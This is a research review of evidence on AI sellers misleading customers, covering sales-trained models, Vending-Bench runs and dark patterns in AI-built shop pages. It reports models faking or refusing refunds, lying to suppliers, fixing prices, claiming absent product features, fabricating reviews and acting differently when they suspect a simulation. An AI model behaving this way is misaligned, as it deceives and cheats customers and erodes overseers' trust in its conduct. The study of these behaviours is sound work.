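Unlike a bandit or Q-learner, a language model writes its own sales text, so training it on sales can reward any claim that wins customers, including false ones that nobody listed in advance. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*, measuring misrepresentation of products, not hidden fees.

### Two ways of training on sales

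El and Zou used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They took 1,024 descriptions of electronics from Amazon for training and another 1,024 for testing. They told the models to write a one-paragraph pitch that encourages customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description", so any misrepresentation violated the instructions.

For each training product, the model wrote two pitches, with some reasoning before each. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 buyers with different biographies, some borrowed from film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each buyer read both pitches, wrote down some thoughts and chose a pitch.

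The first training method keeps the pitch that most buyers chose, along with the reasoning behind it, and adjusts the model to make that text more likely. The second method also trains the model to predict the buyers' thoughts, which may show it which parts of a pitch they liked. Training reduces the quantity

loss = −log P(winning pitch | product) − λ × Σ log P(buyer's thoughts | product, both pitches)

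where P is the probability the model gives to a text, and the sum covers all 20 buyers. In the first method λ is 0, and in the second it is 1. Neither version contains a term for truth.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version to sell the test products, again to simulated buyers. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

| Model | Trained on | Misrepresentation before | After | Relative rise | Wins above 50% |
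|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57% | 0.1 points |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and thoughts | 0.91% | 1.27% | 40% | 0.5 points |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 2.28% | 2.41% | 6% | 6.3 points |
| Llama | Winning pitches and thoughts | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14% | 5.9 points |

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by only 6 percent.

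### Did the pressure to sell cause the rise?

The absolute changes are small. In Qwen's largest increase, GPT-4o flagged about 15 of 1,024 pitches instead of 9. If the pitches are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

Llama's increase is even less certain. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times. In each of two rounds, it flagged 26 pitches from the untrained Llama and 26 from the version trained on buyers' thoughts. The whole 14 percent rise comes from the other round, in which it flagged 18 from the untrained model and 28 from the trained one.

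The direction of the change is more consistent than its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with buyers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose again for both models under both methods, with the largest increase, from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, in Llama trained on buyers' thoughts. It therefore rose in all eight comparisons, although these aren't fully independent because each untrained model's result is the baseline for two of them.

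However, misrepresentation didn't rise most where sales rose most. With the first set of buyers, Qwen gained almost nothing in sales while its misrepresentation rose by about half. With the second set, it gained 4.0 and 7.8 points in sales, but its misrepresentation rose only from 1.17 to about 1.25 percent. If Qwen were winning customers by misleading them, the larger sales gain should have come with the larger rise in misrepresentation. Perhaps any further training on its own sales pitches would have made them slightly less accurate. El and Zou didn't train a copy on randomly chosen pitches, so their results can't rule this out.

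False claims also can't explain most of Llama's success. With the first set of buyers, training raised the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product by at most 0.3 percentage points. Even if all those extra pitches turned losses into wins, they would account for 0.3 of the roughly 6 points it gained. With the second set, the largest rise in misrepresentation was 1.1 points, in a version that gained 7.1.

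The same is true of El and Zou's test with real people. They showed 38 participants 49 pairs of pitches and asked which pitch in each pair would make them more likely to buy. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. At Llama's rate of misrepresentation, only one or two of the 49 pairs would contain a flagged pitch, so participants must mostly have preferred its pitches for other reasons. The result does suggest that training on simulated buyers can make text more persuasive to people. They could have been responding to clearer writing or to exaggeration that GPT-4o did not flag.

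GPT-4o's instructions were poorly suited to finding false claims, because they told it to check whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive business conduct, not whether the pitch contradicts the product description. Human reviewers agreed with its verdict on 18 of 20 sales examples, but that sample is too small to show how many false pitches it missed. If one in every hundred pitches it passed was false, the true number of false pitches from the untrained Qwen would be about twice the number GPT-4o reported.

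El and Zou give the example of a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model didn't mention the material, the model trained on winning pitches advertised the case's "high-quality materials", and the one trained on buyers' thoughts described soft, flexible silicone. The product description doesn't mention silicone, but the simulated buyers had no way to discover this. Real buyers might return the case or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise fabrication.

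### Training on approval

Stronger evidence comes from shopping assistants trained on customer approval. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an assistant the prices and features of three products. A simulated customer who couldn't see the features asked for something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution. After deciding what to buy, the customer compared two versions of the assistant's service and chose the better one. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training.

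The experiment varied when the customer gave feedback. In one condition, the customer gave it immediately. In the other, the customer first learned whether the purchased product had the requested feature. The customer's real benefit was scored as −1 for a purchase without the feature and 0 for no purchase. For a purchase with the feature, the score was the lowest price of any product with that feature divided by the price paid.

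With immediate feedback, a trained Llama-2-7B earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average benefit was −0.71. With delayed feedback, the rating fell to 0.41 but the benefit rose to 0.18. Both versions were trained in the same way, so the difference comes from what they were rewarded for, not from further training itself. El and Zou's experiment has no such comparison.

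In a study with 200 people, participants rated the two kinds of assistant almost equally right after the conversation, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, 64 percent of those who had used the assistant trained on immediate approval regretted their decision, compared with 23 percent of those who had used the other.

A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured the false claims directly. It tested a Llama-3-8B assistant on the cheapest of three products and controlled what information the assistant had about the feature the customer wanted. When that information showed that the feature was missing, the assistant claimed the product had it in 11.8 percent of cases before approval training and 67.9 percent afterwards. When the information didn't cover the feature, such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.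 Multiple-choice questions about the same products suggested that the model had mostly stopped reporting the facts, rather than become much more confused about them.

These increases are about a hundred times as large as those in *Moloch's Bargain*, probably in large part because the tests were designed differently. Liang and colleagues tested cases where the customer wanted a particular feature and an honest answer would disappoint them. El and Zou's models could make an ordinary product sound appealing without inventing anything. Deception may therefore remain rare across a whole catalogue but become common for the products whose faults matter most to the customer.

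Liang and colleagues cite 2024 work on this effect. Wen and colleagues found that training on feedback can teach models to mislead people, and Williams and colleagues studied manipulation by models trained on user feedback. Later work suggests that a minority of biased users can be enough to increase deception. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), a model's deception rate rose from 26.9 to 30.5 percent after training on feedback from a population in which 10 percent of users were biased.

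### When rewarding the company's interest didn't increase lying

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a contrary result. Its language-model agents handle customer service for companies that prefer not to pay what they owe. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card, but the agent has a private note with instructions to avoid cash refunds. The researchers first check that the model knows what the customer is owed, so that they don't count ignorance as lying.

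They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on those of its own conversations that ended as the company preferred. The model lied in 51 percent of cases before training and 52 percent afterwards. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 9. Training it instead on conversations in which customers received what they were owed reduced lying to 40 percent, a statistically clear fall.

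The setup may explain why training did not increase lying. Only 10 percent of the untrained model's conversations ended as the company preferred, while 49 percent ended with the customer getting what they were owed, so the company's version had far fewer examples to learn from. The model also lied half the time before training, because the private note gave it a reason to.

Another result from the same experiments shows why a comparison condition matters. In conversations without the private note, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41 to 77 percent after training on conversations in which the agent had lied, and to 76 percent after training on conversations in which it had been honest. The reward for dishonesty therefore can't have caused the increase.

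Training on profit can also teach a seller to earn more in ways that don't depend on lying. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the seller's gains earned more than much larger general-purpose models. The larger models tended to accept early, low-margin deals, while the trained seller learned to find out how much buyers valued each item and to match buyers with items.

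### Clicks and purchases by real customers

Companies already train models on what real customers do. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model Meta built to suggest advertising text. Meta collected past ads that differed only in their wording and trained a scoring model to predict which version would get more clicks. It then trained the writing model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to produce text with high scores.

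In a ten-week experiment in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model, trained on clicks, or one that only imitated good ads. The click-trained model raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues analyse clicks, views and the number of ads created, none of which measures whether the text became less truthful. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use, so a person who knew the product could reject a false claim.

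In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) measured honesty in a trial of Javo, a sales chatbot, on 100 live websites. Javo's developers trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations and taught it to prefer replies after which customers had moved closer to buying. They also added 34,000 examples that taught it not to make claims missing from a shop's catalogue or offer terms outside the shop's policy.

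Among visitors who used the chat, Javo raised the share who bought, booked or became a sales lead by 21.6 percent compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same interface. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 percent of Javo's messages and 0.56 percent of GPT-5.2's. Training on sales can therefore coincide with fewer unsupported claims, at least when the training also covers honesty. However, Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo and reports no independent statistical review or study registration.

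A version of Javo without the honesty examples scored slightly higher than the full version on a sales test with simulated customers, at 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01. On a separate test of following shop policy and completing customers' requests, it succeeded 58 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the original model and 73 percent for the full version. This suggests that training for sales alone can make an agent less reliable about a shop's rules, though the test doesn't measure deception. Tannenbaum didn't report how often this version made false claims to real customers.

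An agent could do well on all these measures of honesty and still hide a fee. El and Zou's buyers chose between two descriptions of the same product, and Liang and colleagues counted false claims about features. In Tannenbaum's trial, a filter compared the prices and policies in each message with the shop's data, and auditors looked for unsupported claims, unauthorised offers and pressure tactics. A chatbot that quoted a hotel's room rate and left out its resort fee could pass both the filter and the audit.

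The closest measure is what Liang and colleagues call paltering, misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Their example is an investment pitch that mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. They found that approval training made paltering more frequent and more harmful. Quoting a price without a compulsory fee misleads in the same way, but they didn't test prices separately.

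Training on clicks could encourage a model to leave out information such as fees more than training on completed purchases would. On StubHub, holding back fees until checkout brought more clicks on tickets, but many of those visitors then left without buying. A model trained on clicks would be rewarded for all the extra clicks, including those from people who never bought a ticket.

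## Do AI agents told only to make a profit mislead their customers?

When a company uses a language model as a seller without training it on sales, how the model treats customers depends on its earlier training, its prompt and what happens during the run. Much of the evidence on such sellers comes from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated and real businesses.

### A year with a vending machine

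In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The model searches for wholesalers, orders from them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. According to the prompt, its primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

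Suppliers may try to cheat the model, deliveries may arrive late, and unhappy customers can write at any time to demand a refund. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week, but Andon Labs does not list the treatment of past customers among them. If that treatment has no effect on sales, a model that refunds $3 ends the year $3 poorer than one that ignores the email. A real shop that ignored such emails would risk bad reviews and disputed card payments.

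The vending machine leaves little room for consumer obfuscation. A customer sees one price for a can of cola and pays it, so the model has no fees to hide and no terms to complicate. The benchmark therefore tests whether a profit goal leads a model to cheat customers after they have paid, which is close to hidden pricing but not the same.

Vending-Bench Arena adds competition. Several models run machines at the same location and sell to the same customers, who almost always choose the cheapest option. The models can email one another, trade goods and see their rivals' prices, but each is scored on its own balance.

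### How successive models handled refunds

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, earned an average of $8,018, a record at the time. It did so partly by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. The website Claude World reports that, in its review of the year, the model listed "refund avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. The false confirmation is the clearest case in these tests of a model misleading a customer. It can also do more harm than an open refusal, because a customer who expects the money has no reason to complain.

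Its successor, Opus 4.7, received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also received hundreds, refunded every customer and still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Andon Labs found none of the lies about refunds or deception of suppliers that it had seen in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with rivals, though less often. In one run it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 percent after making such an agreement, so customers paid more even though no one had misled them.

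Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7, apparently because it fell for fraudulent suppliers and often left its machine nearly empty, not because it was honest. It paid one supplier more than $9,000 for a "membership". More worryingly, it seemed to turn down misconduct for fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. A model motivated by fear of punishment has little reason to pay a refund if nothing happens when it refuses.

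The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote and reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, the units of text that a model processes, with no clear penalty. Although it withheld money that customers were owed, Andon Labs did not catch it lying to them about refunds, and the Japanese site TechFeed notes that it did not repeat Opus 4.6's false promises to pay them.

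Agents didn't need to refuse refunds to win, either. GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 in refunds per run and still beat Opus 5 in the Arena. When it ran a machine alone, its final balance averaged $9,619, so refunds on that scale would have cost it about 1 percent of that.

| Model | Average final balance when alone | Treatment of refund requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Falsely told a customer it had paid |
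| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Paid none |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Paid all |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Paid $8.54 in six Arena runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid $655 in six Arena runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Refused most |

The last two rows come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Opus 5.5 had given up price cartels, considering and rejecting them about thirty times, but it still refused refunds and lied to suppliers. xAI's Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The more expensive GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest average balance, $15,515.

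The models in these posts lied mostly to suppliers, probably because those lies pay better. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. The lie saved 35 cents on every can it ordered from then on, while ignoring a refund request saves a few dollars once. The same models might mislead customers more often if doing so were as profitable, but running a vending machine gives them few chances.

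### False claims in emails between sellers

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* analyzes 2,583 emails, also from the Arena, that 13 models sent to rival sellers, not to customers, in 20 simulated years. Li, Acquisti, Petersson and Bakker counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, a proposal to fix prices, manipulation or a verifiably false claim, whether or not the sender acted on it. One of the four works at Andon Labs.

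One language model classified the emails, and a program then checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. The overall misalignment rate was 12.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 8.9 to 16.6 percent. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21 percent involved collusion. When Li and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with classifiers from Google and OpenAI, they got misalignment rates of 11.5 and 10.4 percent.

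Most of these false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. Li and colleagues had another model read summaries of the senders' reasoning. Among 131 emails with false claims, it found none in which the reasoning confirmed an intent to mislead, and two alternative classifiers found only four and five. Most of the false claims were about past payments or transfers of goods. The senders could have checked every false payment claim against their bank records, and in 73 percent of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day.

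The summaries can leave out intent to deceive, so these counts are minimums. The reasoning also showed that 69 emails that had looked innocent were knowingly misleading. Even so, the 12.6 percent figure is weaker evidence of deliberate deception than Andon Labs' reports about suppliers. In its September tests, Andon Labs called a false statement a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number.

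Models were more likely to send a misaligned email when they were short of stock or had recently received one from the rival they were writing to. Low stock multiplied the odds by 1.58 and a recent misaligned email by 1.65. Either would raise a 12 percent chance to about 18 percent. The low-stock result is less certain, because the effect was smaller with the other two classifiers' labels and could have been due to chance. A seller with little stock may misstate facts to get goods from a rival, or it may be too busy to check them.

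If pressure to make money caused the false claims, they should be more common when revenue is falling. Li and colleagues found no such pattern, but they could test for one in only 196 emails, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Misaligned emails also became less common as the year went on.

More capable models were neither more nor less honest. Among the 12 models that had also run a machine alone, the correlation between a model's profit ranking and its rate of misaligned emails was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Stronger models didn't single out weaker ones either. The rates for individual models ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent, although some models sent very few emails. Rates varied more between versions from the same developer than between developers, which is consistent with successive Claude models improving and then getting worse. A company that switches to a newer version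 of a model therefore can't assume it will be as honest as the last one.

The 12.6 percent rate can't be applied to messages sent to consumers. A seller has reasons to mislead a rival that it doesn't have with a customer who wants a $3 refund, because a rival can supply goods or agree to keep prices high.

### Did the prompt ask for it?

Whether this misconduct was uninstructed depends on the prompt. According to Manthorpe (2026), the prompt in *Claude Opus 4.6* told the model to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Li and colleagues report, by contrast, that the Arena's instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged any particular conduct. They searched the 52 of 58 saved requests that a program could read and found no terms related to deception or collusion.

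Both accounts can be true, because "whatever it takes" doesn't mention deception or collusion. The search shows that nobody named the practices, but it can't show that the instructions were neutral. An employee given the same order might reasonably conclude that the boss had waived the usual limits.

Refusing or faking a refund still counts as uninstructed, since the prompt doesn't mention either. But the operator told the model that only money counts, which limits what the result can show. A model with a more ordinary instruction to run a profitable shop might pay the refunds.

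The wording can't be the whole explanation, because in the same Arena games GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and Opus 4.7 refunded none. But this comparison doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 would have paid refunds under a milder prompt. Testing that would require running the same model with and without the phrase, much as So added and removed a paragraph about profit.

A model can also learn from the simulation that nobody is supervising it. In the Opus 5 tests, the models could report problems to a management address, but every report received an automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon", and management never stepped in. TechRepublic compares this to companies that give an agent a hard target and a weak way to raise concerns. If a model ignores its first refund request without consequence, it may ignore the next, even if the prompt said nothing about refunds.

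A more specific motive can produce far more lying, as it did in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. The customer-service agent in that experiment got the idea of withholding refunds from a private note, which didn't include an instruction to lie. In Vending-Bench, the models had to work out for themselves that withholding refunds would raise their balance. That was an easy inference, far from inventing a new practice, because human text contains many examples of companies stalling on refunds.

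Whether a model behaves honestly may also depend on the goal it is given. GPT-6 Astra never lied in Andon Labs' tests, but when *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) gave it a revenue target in a simulated coffee market, it proposed sham trades to a rival. The trades would have inflated both firms' reported revenue but would not have misled any consumer.

### Models that suspect a simulation

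Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and several later Claude models did too. A model that thinks its customers are imaginary may treat an unpaid refund as a move in a game. The tests would then overstate how badly it would treat real people. Fable 5's remark that customers were part of the simulation is direct evidence for this objection.

However, the same suspicion may also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishments the simulation might contain, and it once declined to collude because that was "probably against the rules". Since the bias may run in either direction, nobody can correct for it by assuming that models would behave better in reality than in the tests.

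Fable 5's belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain its misconduct. In one run, it rejected price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then later considered proposing it under the name of "market stabilization". It had already dismissed the excuse that nobody real would suffer, and used a different one. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had thought that nothing in the simulation mattered, it should have had no objection to fraud. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect rather than conduct that does the most harm, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

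In a broader reply, summarised by TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from real work. A model that runs a real shop sees the same kinds of emails, balances and tool results as one in a simulation. If it wrongly concludes that its customers are simulated, misconduct that was harmless in the test will harm real people.

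Opus 5 did better in Anthropic's own tests. When Anthropic released the model, five days before Andon Labs published its results, the company reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can deceive less often in standard audits and still withhold refunds when a year-long task rewards it only for making money. A company choosing a model to run a shop would learn more from the year-long task, provided that the model didn't treat it as a test and behave differently.

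### Agents in real shops

In real shops there is no doubt that the customers exist, and in the early ones the agents were too generous to customers rather than exploitative. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs ran in 2025, a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It also priced some products below cost. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, a false statement that could only have lost the shop money.

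A later shop in a newspaper's offices did no better. It started with $1,000, with one agent running the kiosk and another acting as chief executive. Futurism reports that the shop ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

These shops don't prove that models treat real customers more kindly than simulated ones. The models in Project Vend were older than those that refused refunds in Vending-Bench, and some customers enjoyed seeing what they could get out of them. An agent that gives in to anyone who argues may be generous because it is easily persuaded rather than because it cares about fairness. The simulated customers sent requests that a model could ignore. To separate these explanations, Andon Labs would have to test the same model in both settings, with customers making the same complaints.

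Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists scamming customers among the kinds of misconduct the company looks for. By that month, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines, which had made more than $14,000 in sales to over 500 people. That is a small operation by retail standards, but large enough to show how an agent handles ordinary complaints from paying customers.

The newest test with real money offers little evidence about how agents treat customers. In late November 2026, Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, to run on their own for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The rules required easy refunds, so the models weren't free to choose a refund policy as they were in the simulation. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make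 Me a Million-Bench* also add up to only 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude's businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales and lost the least, an average of $89 per business.

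## Do AI systems hide fees or add dark patterns when they design the shop and its terms?

The language models that ran vending machines had no fees to hide, but a model that designs a shop's web pages or sets its terms has many more ways to mislead. Researchers who examined web pages built by language models found many dark patterns, but almost none involved fees. The closest test of hidden fees is Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market, where language-model sellers choose how much to charge in fees, where to disclose them and how hard it is to cancel.

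### An audit of 1,080 shop components

In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked language models to code individual components of an online shop, such as a shopping cart or a banner advertising deals. After a first round with 312 components, they ran a larger audit of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model built 15 types of component six times under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,080 components.

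One prompt didn't mention anybody's interests, another included an instruction to serve users, and a third listed business aims such as larger orders and returning visitors. None called for anything deceptive, so the dark patterns that appeared were uninstructed. However, all three prompts required the component to closely resemble one on a real shopping site, which could lead a model to copy common sales tactics.

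Four people with a background in interaction design labelled the components, using a published classification of dark patterns. After the first 30, they found that they often couldn't tell from a picture alone whether a component used a dark pattern. A sign-up form is harmless if the customer asked for it, but not if it covers the page and has no close button. Chen and colleagues therefore had the models explain their design choices, what makes the component appear and what users can do with it. The annotators often disagreed at first, so they tightened their definitions. Their final agreement averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A pattern counted only if at least two annotators marked it.

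By this standard, 603 components (55.8 percent) contained at least one dark pattern, and 30.6 percent contained two or more. The share with at least one ranged from 46.3 percent for DeepSeek to 60.7 percent for Gemini. All 72 deal banners had a dark pattern, compared with 5.6 percent of search panels. The annotators found 1,061 instances in all.

| Type | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
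| Interface interference | 63.2% | A red button chosen to create urgency |
| Forced action | 15.3% | A sign-up window that nobody can dismiss |
| Social engineering | 14.0% | A warning that cancelling means losing benefits for good |
| Obstruction | 3.4% | A shopping cart that doesn't let customers remove items |
| Sneaking | 3.4% | A high rating without the number of people who gave it |

Many of these are much milder than a hidden fee. In 226 instances, the model used colour to encourage a click, which many shoppers would consider ordinary advertising. Another 114 involved missing information, often a privacy policy left off a sign-up form.

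A fee disclosed late would count as sneaking, which covers information that a page delays or disguises. The annotators found only 37 instances of sneaking, and 24 were product lists that showed ratings without the number of raters. The components where a fee would normally appear were also among the less affected. Of the 15 component types, the shopping cart ranked tenth and the page of shipping options and add-ons ranked twelfth.

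The audit is weak evidence that the models would have been honest about fees, because it gave them almost no chance to hide one. Drip pricing needs at least two steps, and the models designed one component at a time. They also had no compulsory charge to disclose. To test for drip pricing, a researcher would have to ask a model to design a whole purchase process, from the first page to the payment screen, and tell it what the shop charges.

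### What a sales goal adds

When the prompt named business aims, 68.3 percent of components contained a dark pattern, compared with 52.5 percent when it mentioned nobody's interests. The aims raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The number of dark pattern instances rose from 294 to 504. Of the 210 additional instances, 175 were interface interference and 31 were social engineering. Forced action, obstruction and sneaking together accounted for only four, so a general wish for more sales did not make the models noticeably more likely to sneak something past the customer.

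Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, found a larger increase in a smaller study. They had 20 people use ChatGPT to build pages for an invented shoe shop. Half built a product catalogue, and half built a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked ChatGPT twice to improve the shop's results, for example by getting more customers to buy its own brand of shoe. The researchers excluded anyone who named a design element, said how to change one or used words such as "force", so that the design decisions were left to ChatGPT.

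Six of the 20 first versions contained a dark pattern. After the two requests for better results, all 20 did, with an average of five each. ChatGPT made up discounts, customer reviews and sales figures for a fictional shoe, including a claim that more than 10,000 had been sold. It gave only one participant anything like a warning, saying that a pre-ticked newsletter box needs careful handling.

Krauß and colleagues also gave five participants' prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude's final pages contained between two and six dark patterns, and Gemini's contained at most two. Gemini sometimes recommended changes without putting them into the code, so its count may understate what it would have done. Claude once warned about the legal and ethical risks of its design after building it.

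Part of the increase may come from the extra rounds of revision, since each one gives the model a chance to add something. The study had no comparison group with two rounds of revision but no sales goal. Chen and colleagues' audit avoids this problem because every component came from a single request and only the stated interests differed. The smaller increase they measured is therefore the better estimate of the effect of a sales goal by itself.

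The shoe-shop study provides little evidence about fees. The closest pattern, found on four pages, was a sign-up that ChatGPT had disguised or ticked in advance. Ten participants built a checkout page, where a fee revealed late in the purchase would normally appear, but they were asking for more newsletter subscribers, and hiding a fee wouldn't help with that.

### Asking for restraint

Telling the models to serve users lowered the share of components with a dark pattern from 52.5 to 46.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that usability advice can encourage manipulation, since a model told to make functions highly visible may respond with a brighter sales banner.

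In a second study, the researchers tried three other prompts. The first told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design. The second listed six practices to avoid, including hiding or delaying important information. The third listed twelve human values to respect, including trust, autonomy, informed consent and users' economic interests. They tested the prompts on six types of component, using Gemini and DeepSeek, which had the highest and lowest rates in the first study. The table compares the results with those for the same components in the first study.

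| Prompt | Gemini components with a dark pattern (of 36) | DeepSeek components with a dark pattern (of 36) | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated interest | 22 | 17 | 54.2% |
| User interests | 19 | 22 | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive design | 17 | 18 | 48.6% |
| List of practices to avoid | 16 | 17 | 45.8% |
| Human values | 11 | 17 | 38.9% |

The human-values prompt reduced the rate by 15.3 points. The models' explanations suggest that the value of informed consent led to a button marked "View Details" instead of "Buy Now", and that the aim of keeping users calm led to neutral colours. But the whole reduction came from Gemini. DeepSeek produced 17 components with dark patterns whether or not the prompt mentioned values. Across the five prompts, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in five.

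Chen and colleagues never combined the instruction behind the 15.3-point fall with business aims, so their results don't show whether it would cancel the 15.8-point rise from those aims. The combination matters because a shop owner who asks a model for a website usually wants sales. The result also doesn't extend to fees, because the annotators had found only one instance of sneaking in the 144 comparison components, leaving almost none for the new prompts to reduce.

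### Recalled from human websites

The models probably learned these designs from human-built websites, which contain many examples. Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, about 11 percent of those they searched, and popular sites were more likely to have them. They also identified 22 outside companies whose products let shops add such patterns, so the same designs recur across many sites.

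ChatGPT's comments in the shoe-shop study fit this explanation. It justified its changes with marketing terms such as "social proof" and "FOMO" (fear of missing out), and it correctly predicted each device's intended effect on customers. It seems to have connected a request for more sales with advice that marketers have published for years.

AI design tools also tend to produce similar pages for very different clients. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a course in which 73 students each used the website builder Lovable to make a site for a different business. The students earned marks for originality and for avoiding a generic AI look, but their designs still converged. Shin, Gao and colleagues, in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, note that generative AI often reproduces the dominant styles in its training data. But Lovable's hidden instructions could also make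 its sites look alike, so convergence alone doesn't show that training data is the cause.

Social engineering, such as false urgency and claims about other customers, made up 91 percent of the dark patterns on human-designed sites but 14 percent of those in the AI-generated components. Interface interference made up 5.6 percent of the human patterns and 63.2 percent of the AI ones. These differences seem at first to count against recall, because the proportions should be closer if the models were copying people.

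Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers collected the data. Mathur and colleagues' software analysed only text, so it couldn't detect manipulative colours or oversized buttons, while the annotators of the AI components looked at pictures. Testimonials and messages about other shoppers also fit more naturally on a full page than in an isolated component, and ChatGPT used plenty of testimonials when it built whole pages for the shoe shop.

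None of these studies rules out that AI systems could invent new kinds of deceptive design. After their experiment, Krauß and colleagues asked ChatGPT to create some. It displayed a warning and then described eight. Most were known patterns with something added, such as a five-second countdown on a trivial choice like swiping to accept a free trial. This suggests that ChatGPT can recombine familiar tricks to some extent. However, the researchers had asked for deception, and nobody tested whether the new designs would work on customers.

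In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, Lin proposes an audit that would come closer to measuring hidden prices. It would collect 600 designs from AI website builders, including subscription upgrades with several steps, and compare neutral requests with requests to maximise sales. Unlike a simple tally, which counts a red button the same as a hidden charge, the audit would score practices by severity. The highest score would go to those that cost customers money directly, such as adding items to a cart or turning a free trial into a paid plan without warning.

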